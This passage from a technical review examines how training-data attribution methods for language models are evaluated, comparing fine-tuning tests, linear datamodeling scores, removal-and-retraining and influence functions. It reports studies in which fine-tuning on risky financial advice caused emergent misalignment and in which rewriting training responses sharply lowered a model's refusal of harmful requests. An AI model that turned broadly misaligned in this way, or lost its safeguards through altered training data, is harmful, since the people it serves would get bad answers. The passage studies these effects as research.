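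But the kind of text doesn't explain TrackStar's weakness, because DABGO did well on the same text with closely related information. For small steps, the difference in a training example's loss between DABGO's two copies is proportional to a gradient dot product in which each parameter is rescaled, much as in TrackStar. Unlike TrackStar, DABGO needs no compression and doesn't scale the gradients to length 1. The match isn't exact, because Berdoz and colleagues' steps were not small. If they had been, using only the copy that made the text more likely would have given the same ranking as using only the other copy, but the two rankings scored 22.5% and 83.4% for the top three examples. DABGO also ranks by absolute change, which suits an absolute measure.

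TrackStar's retrievals suggest more directly that something went wrong with the ranking itself. Its top result for the text on ancient Rome was a list of rulers in the British Isles, and its top result for a battlefield scene generated from a novel was a passage on imagination from a guide to public speaking. These are only two examples, and Chang and colleagues also saw irrelevant results. But if such results were typical, TrackStar would score close to random on any version of the test. Berdoz and colleagues don't report how far they compressed the gradients, and in *LoRIF* that choice alone changed the score by a factor of two.

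The averaging makes the size of BM25's lead uncertain. With only 25 texts, the average change would be 159.1% if one text became 41 times as likely and the other 24 didn't change. A near-copy in the training data could easily cause such a rise. The median change, or the average change in log-likelihood, would show whether BM25 helps with most texts or only with a few.

The remaining possible explanations are therefore a poor TrackStar ranking, shared phrases that favour BM25, and an average that a few texts can dominate. The optimiser is another possibility, since Berdoz and colleagues don't name the one they used for the test step. Running both methods on short facts and generated text from the same model, with signed changes in log-likelihood per token, would distinguish most of these explanations. Chang and colleagues have already published part of the material needed, TrackStar's retrievals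 for 200 story summaries written by their 8-billion-parameter model, but they haven't published tail-patch scores for them.

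## Does the test agree with removing examples and retraining?

The comparisons so far measure how a trained model changes when it is fine-tuned on the selected examples. Measuring how much those examples contributed to the model's original output requires removing them and retraining. Only a few studies run both tests, and the evidence on whether they agree is mixed.

### Why adding and removing can diverge

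Suppose ten training documents state, in different words, that a bridge opened in 1931, and the developer trains the model until it gives "1931" a probability of 0.90. If the developer removed one document and retrained to the same level, training would take slightly longer, but the model would still end at 0.90. Yet fine-tuning the finished model on that document can still raise the probability. In a minimal model with two possible answers and one adjustable score, one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 2 raises it from 0.900 to 0.917.

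Now suppose only one document gives the date, and the model trains on it until the answer has a probability of 0.999. Another step on that document would barely raise the probability because the document is saturated. Without the document, the model would have to guess, and might give the answer a probability of 0.05.

| Change | Ten documents | One document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.999 |
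| One more step on one document | 0.917 | 0.999002 |
| Remove one document and retrain | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Remove every document with the date and retrain | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The fine-tuning test ranks the document the model didn't need above the one it did. Removing a single document and retraining gives the opposite ranking. Only removing the whole group shows that the model depended on its training data in both cases. The effects of individual removals also don't add up to the effect of removing the group. In the ten-document case, removing any one document has no effect, but removing all ten lowers the probability by 85 percentage points.

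The two tests can also disagree because of timing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out that some data becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. For example, texts that introduce a notation early in training might make thousands of later texts easier to learn. Removing them could do lasting damage, even though one more training step on them at the end would do nothing.

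When many documents state the same fact, it is harder to find the full group to remove. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of documents stating each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of true sources that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. At that rate, removing every source it found would leave about 27 documents stating the fact. Retraining might then show no change, even though every removed document was a true source.

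### The linear datamodeling score

The usual way to check attribution scores against retraining is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. For one test instance, it works as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the examples, often half.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the test instance, such as the log-likelihood of the target text.
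3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs.

In symbols, if f(Sⱼ) is the output after training on subset Sⱼ and τᵢ is the attribution score of example i, then

linear datamodeling score = ρ( f(Sⱼ), Σ τᵢ over the examples i in Sⱼ ), across j = 1, …, m

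A method's result is the average over all test instances. As a small example, suppose four training examples, A to D, have scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1, and a researcher retrains on each pair.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Log-likelihood after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | −1.0 |
| A, C | 6 | −1.1 |
| A, D | 4 | −1.4 |
| B, C | 3 | −1.3 |
| B, D | 1 | −1.9 |
| C, D | 0 | −1.8 |

Ranking the subsets by their sums puts two pairs of neighbours in the wrong order, which gives a linear datamodeling score of 0.89. Real scores are much lower. In Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2-small, the best method, EK-FAC, reached 0.39. They used 100 subsets and trained five models on each to reduce noise, so the evaluation took 500 training runs.

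The score assumes that effects add up, and random halves are rarely a hard test of that assumption. A random half of a large dataset leaves out all ten bridge documents about once in 1,024 draws, so there is only a 9% chance that any of 100 subsets does. A model trained on any other subset would give "1931" a probability of 0.90. An attribution method that gave all ten documents high scores would predict differences between subsets that never appear, and its linear datamodeling score would be lower because it correctly identified the sources.

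The sums also include every example in a subset, while a reader of an explanation sees perhaps ten. A method could predict the combined effect of thousands of examples with small individual effects well and still choose a poor top ten.

### Evidence that the measures agree

Li and colleagues compared the linear datamodeling score with the tail-patch score on GPT-2-small, the only one of their models they could feasibly retrain repeatedly. They plotted one point for each combination of method and settings and found a strong linear alignment between the two scores, though they don't give a correlation coefficient. They conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the linear datamodeling score on models too large to retrain.

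RepSim, the only method in the main comparison that doesn't use gradients, fell furthest from the line. Li and colleagues suspect that, without gradients, it misses the examples that would change the parameters most in a single step. The agreement is therefore mostly among gradient-based methods. Many of the points are probably the same method at different levels of compression, and keeping more of the gradient should improve scores on both measures.

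The agreement looks weaker between different formulas. The plain dot product had 84% of EK-FAC's tail-patch score in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, which used the same model, but only 15% of EK-FAC's linear datamodeling score in *LoRIF* (0.058 against 0.394). LoGRA did better than EK-FAC on the tail-patch score but worse on the linear datamodeling score. The two papers' implementations may differ, but a small training step should favour the dot product in this way.

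BM25 is missing from the comparison, so the alignment does little to support using the fine-tuning test to compare word overlap with gradients, as Schoenegger and Roth did. In a related experiment, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 examples from Tulu, an instruction dataset. LESS had a linear datamodeling score of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for TF-IDF, a word-overlap method similar to BM25. In Schoenegger and Roth's experiment, which included the same Qwen model and related data, word overlap seems to have done better than LESS. Which approach does better may well depend on the test, although the results don't directly contradict each other, because TF-IDF differs from BM25 and the top ten examples are only part of the dataset.

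Li and colleagues also removed selected examples directly. For each of ten test passages, they deleted the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring training passages and retrained GPT-2-small with three random seeds. They measured the change in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a rise means that the model predicts the test passage less well. These are the results for LoRIF's scores:

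| Training passages removed | Highest-scoring removed | Lowest-scoring removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting data also shortens training, because the number of passes over the data stays the same. But deletions of equal size shorten it equally, so the gap between the two columns reflects which passages were missing. Removing the top 128 passages had about 30 times as much effect per passage as removing the top quarter of the dataset. This is encouraging for small selections, though 128 passages is still far more than a person would read as an explanation.

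In a smaller experiment with 1,024 training passages, Li and colleagues removed 50 randomly chosen passages one at a time. They trained with 50 seeds for each removal and for the full data, which took 2,550 runs. The average Spearman correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Gradient-based scores can therefore predict the effects of individual removals moderately well, at least when each passage is about a thousandth of the data and enough seeds are used to average out the noise. Neither removal experiment includes a tail-patch score, so they support the attribution scores more directly than they support the fine-tuning test.

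*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* offers retraining as a check on its absolute tail-patch score. Berdoz and colleagues took four texts generated by their Gutenberg model, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples for each, and retrained with the original settings. Removing the examples chosen by DABGO consistently led to a higher loss on the texts than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. DABGO also had the highest tail-patch score on Gutenberg for the top 20 examples. This agreement is weak evidence, because a random ordering of the four methods would put DABGO first a quarter of the time, and the retraining test used only four texts.

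The way they divided the books may also have affected the result. Their training examples were windows of 256 tokens that started 128 tokens apart, so each half of a removed example normally also appeared in a neighbouring window. Removing one window would therefore take almost no text out of the training data. A method that selected neighbouring windows together would have an advantage in retraining, whether or not it was better at finding the most influential passage.

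A retraining experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a reason to expect the two tests to disagree. They corrected gradient-based scores for saturation, removed the top-ranked documents from the fact-tracing dataset FTRACE-TREX, and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest number of removals, factual accuracy dropped by 40% with the corrected TRAK scores, compared with 8% with the uncorrected ones. A tail-patch step uses the standard loss, so it wouldn't necessarily show this improvement.

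### Behaviours that survive removal

The results are much less encouraging for the general habits of chat models. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that had not yet been fine-tuned for chat. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

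They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, probes (classifiers trained on the model's internal activations), other activation-based scores, and a language model as a judge. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal rarely did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", but removing 2,500 highly ranked examples didn't make the model say it less often. Even stripping the bold markers from the training text didn't change the share of answers with bold formatting.

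The judge's failure is weaker evidence than the others. Under the published prompt for the feelings behaviour, the judge had to ignore topical relevance and look for indirect signs, such as deference to the user, so it may have missed some of the examples that used the phrase.

Training only on coding problems also produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were less prominent. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned assistant-like personas before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings them out. They also consider that the whole dataset may teach each behaviour a little. In either case, no small group of fine-tuning examples would be necessary for the behaviour, even if one more training step on some of them made it more likely.

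Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems alone. It returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples that the judge or the probe ranked in the top 25% for refusal, so adding and removing examples gave consistent results for this behaviour. The same check would not be very informative for most of the other behaviours, because training on coding problems had already produced them.

The attribution methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew the source of a behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They then removed 6,000 examples according to each ranking and retrained.

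| Ranking used for removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing examples at random took out half the risky advice but left about three-quarters of the misalignment. Filtering by EK-FAC's ranking removed slightly more risky examples than filtering by the activation-based score, but left twice as much misalignment. Either some risky examples matter much more than others, or the results vary a lot between training runs. The table can't show which, because it gives one rate per ranking and no measure of variation.

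A document can also be too large a unit to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter language model. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. When the researchers instead suppressed small clusters of toxic tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The poor results from removing documents therefore don't show that the influence scores were uninformative.

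### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether highly ranked examples could change a model through another intervention when removing them had little effect. Their main case was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples for four models with EK-FAC and selected 2.5% of the data. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept their prompts and replaced the responses. Each run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

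Deleting or doubling the examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and trying other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples had larger and more lasting effects in the intended direction, and it worked better on those that EK-FAC selected than on random ones.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, followed a similar pattern. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are better. Training on the unmodified data gave a score of 0.841. "Helpful" examples are those that EK-FAC ranked as most supportive of refusal.

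| Change | Helpful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the helpful examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, when it should have lowered it more. Doubling the helpful examples' weight also lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Rewriting the responses to discourage refusal had a large effect, which was much larger for the helpful examples than for random ones. On another benchmark of harmful requests, however, the difference was small, with the same rewriting lowering the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for helpful examples and to 0.346 for random ones.

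Doubling an example's weight in a full training run is the closest equivalent to the fine-tuning test, because both give the model more of the same example. Its failure suggests that the disagreement has some cause besides the difference between adding and removing examples. In a full run, training on the rest of the data keeps correcting the model after each step on the example, while the fine-tuning test measures the change before any correction.

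Rewriting a response changes the example's gradient, so it doesn't test what the model learned from the original examples. Luo and colleagues say explicitly that it should not count as a check of the influence estimate. The experiments show that an attribution ranking can identify good places to change the data even when reweighting the existing text has little effect.

### Removing an example while holding other predictions in place

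Researchers have often judged influence functions by retraining without one example at a time. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this is the wrong comparison for neural networks. A retrained network can end up with different parameters for reasons unrelated to the missing example. If the original training stopped early, continuing to train without an example also measures the effect of training for longer.

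Their alternative, the proximal Bregman response function, starts from the finished parameters θ₀ and looks for new parameters θ that minimise

average D(new prediction, present prediction) − (1/n) L(removed example) + (λ/2) |θ − θ₀|²

The first term, averaged over the training data, penalises changes to the model's current predictions. The second rewards a higher loss L on the removed example. The third penalises large changes to the parameters, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures the distance between predictions. For the usual language-model loss, minimising the first term amounts to training on the same data with the model's own predictions in place of the correct answers.

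Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the influence function's estimates and the change in test loss under three procedures.

| Network | Retrain from scratch | Continue from the finished model | Hold predictions in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
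| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between about -0.45 and 0.45 could easily be chance. The results in the last column are all higher than that, so the influence functions did predict what that column measures. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one that retraining from scratch answers. Noise may also have hidden some agreement with retraining from scratch, since Li and colleagues found moderate agreement after averaging over 50 seeds.

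*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this interpretation to language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. The procedure has the same weakness as the fine-tuning test because both start from the finished model. If a document is the only source of a date but is now saturated, removing it in this way has little effect unless λ is very small. With ten sources, the procedure behaves more like retraining, because the penalty for changing predictions on the other nine documents keeps the model from forgetting the date.

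### Training a fresh model on the selection alone

Another option is to fine-tune a new model on only the selected examples and see what it learns. Dagli and colleagues did this with 100,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. For each of 66 tasks, they fine-tuned a fresh 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the 1,000 examples that a method ranked highest. They scored each answer by unigram F1, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer.

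They also calculated linear datamodeling scores for the same base model on the same 100,000 examples. Two of the methods are new here. AirRep compares texts using representations trained for attribution. STRIDE, their own method, learns small adjustments to the model's activations that imitate the effect of training on subsets of the data.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Unigram F1 |
|---|---|---|
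| Random | | 43.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 49.5 |
| LoGRA | 0.133 | 49.9 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 49.5 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.7 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.7 |

All five methods clearly beat random selection, but they differ from each other by less than half a point. TF-IDF barely predicts the results of retraining on random subsets, yet a model learns the tasks as well from its examples as from LESS's. A model can often learn a task from similar texts in a large collection, even if the original model would have learned it without them.

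Training a fresh model avoids the saturation of the finished model, and a selection made up of copies should score lower after a full training run than after a single step. But the F1 scores measure skill at a task, so explaining one output would require checking the probability the fresh model gives it. A handful of examples may also be too few to train a model that can answer at all.

### Which test answers which question

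| Question | Test | Why the effect might be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this selection push the finished model towards its output? | One training step on the selection, compared with random examples | The examples are saturated |
| Did the output depend on this one example? | Retrain without it, over many seeds | Other examples teach the same thing |
| Did the output depend on this group? | Retrain without the group, compared with removing a random group | The group leaves out some of the sources |
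| Do the scores predict the effect of changing the dataset? | Linear datamodeling score | Random subsets rarely remove a whole redundant group |
| Does an influence function correctly estimate the local effect of removal? | Remove the example while holding other predictions in place | The example is saturated or the penalties are too strong |
| Are these examples enough to teach the behaviour? | Train a fresh model on them alone | The selection is too small |
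| Would different responses to these prompts change the model? | Rewrite the responses and retrain | The old responses already resemble the new ones |

Even with only a few retraining runs, a researcher can check the effect of removing examples on many outputs at once. For example, one run could leave out the ten examples selected for each of 50 unrelated outputs, and a second could leave out 500 random examples. If an output depended on its own selected examples, its loss should rise more in the first run. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show how much of the difference is noise. Correlating the rise in loss with prediction support across the 50 outputs would directly measure how well the fine-tuning test agrees with removal.

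The removal has to cover the whole training set, including near-copies that the attribution method never ranked. If one of Schoenegger and Roth's models had learned an answer from 50 similar entries, only about five of those entries would be among the candidates. Removing them would leave about 45 in the training data, and the retrained model would probably give the same answer.
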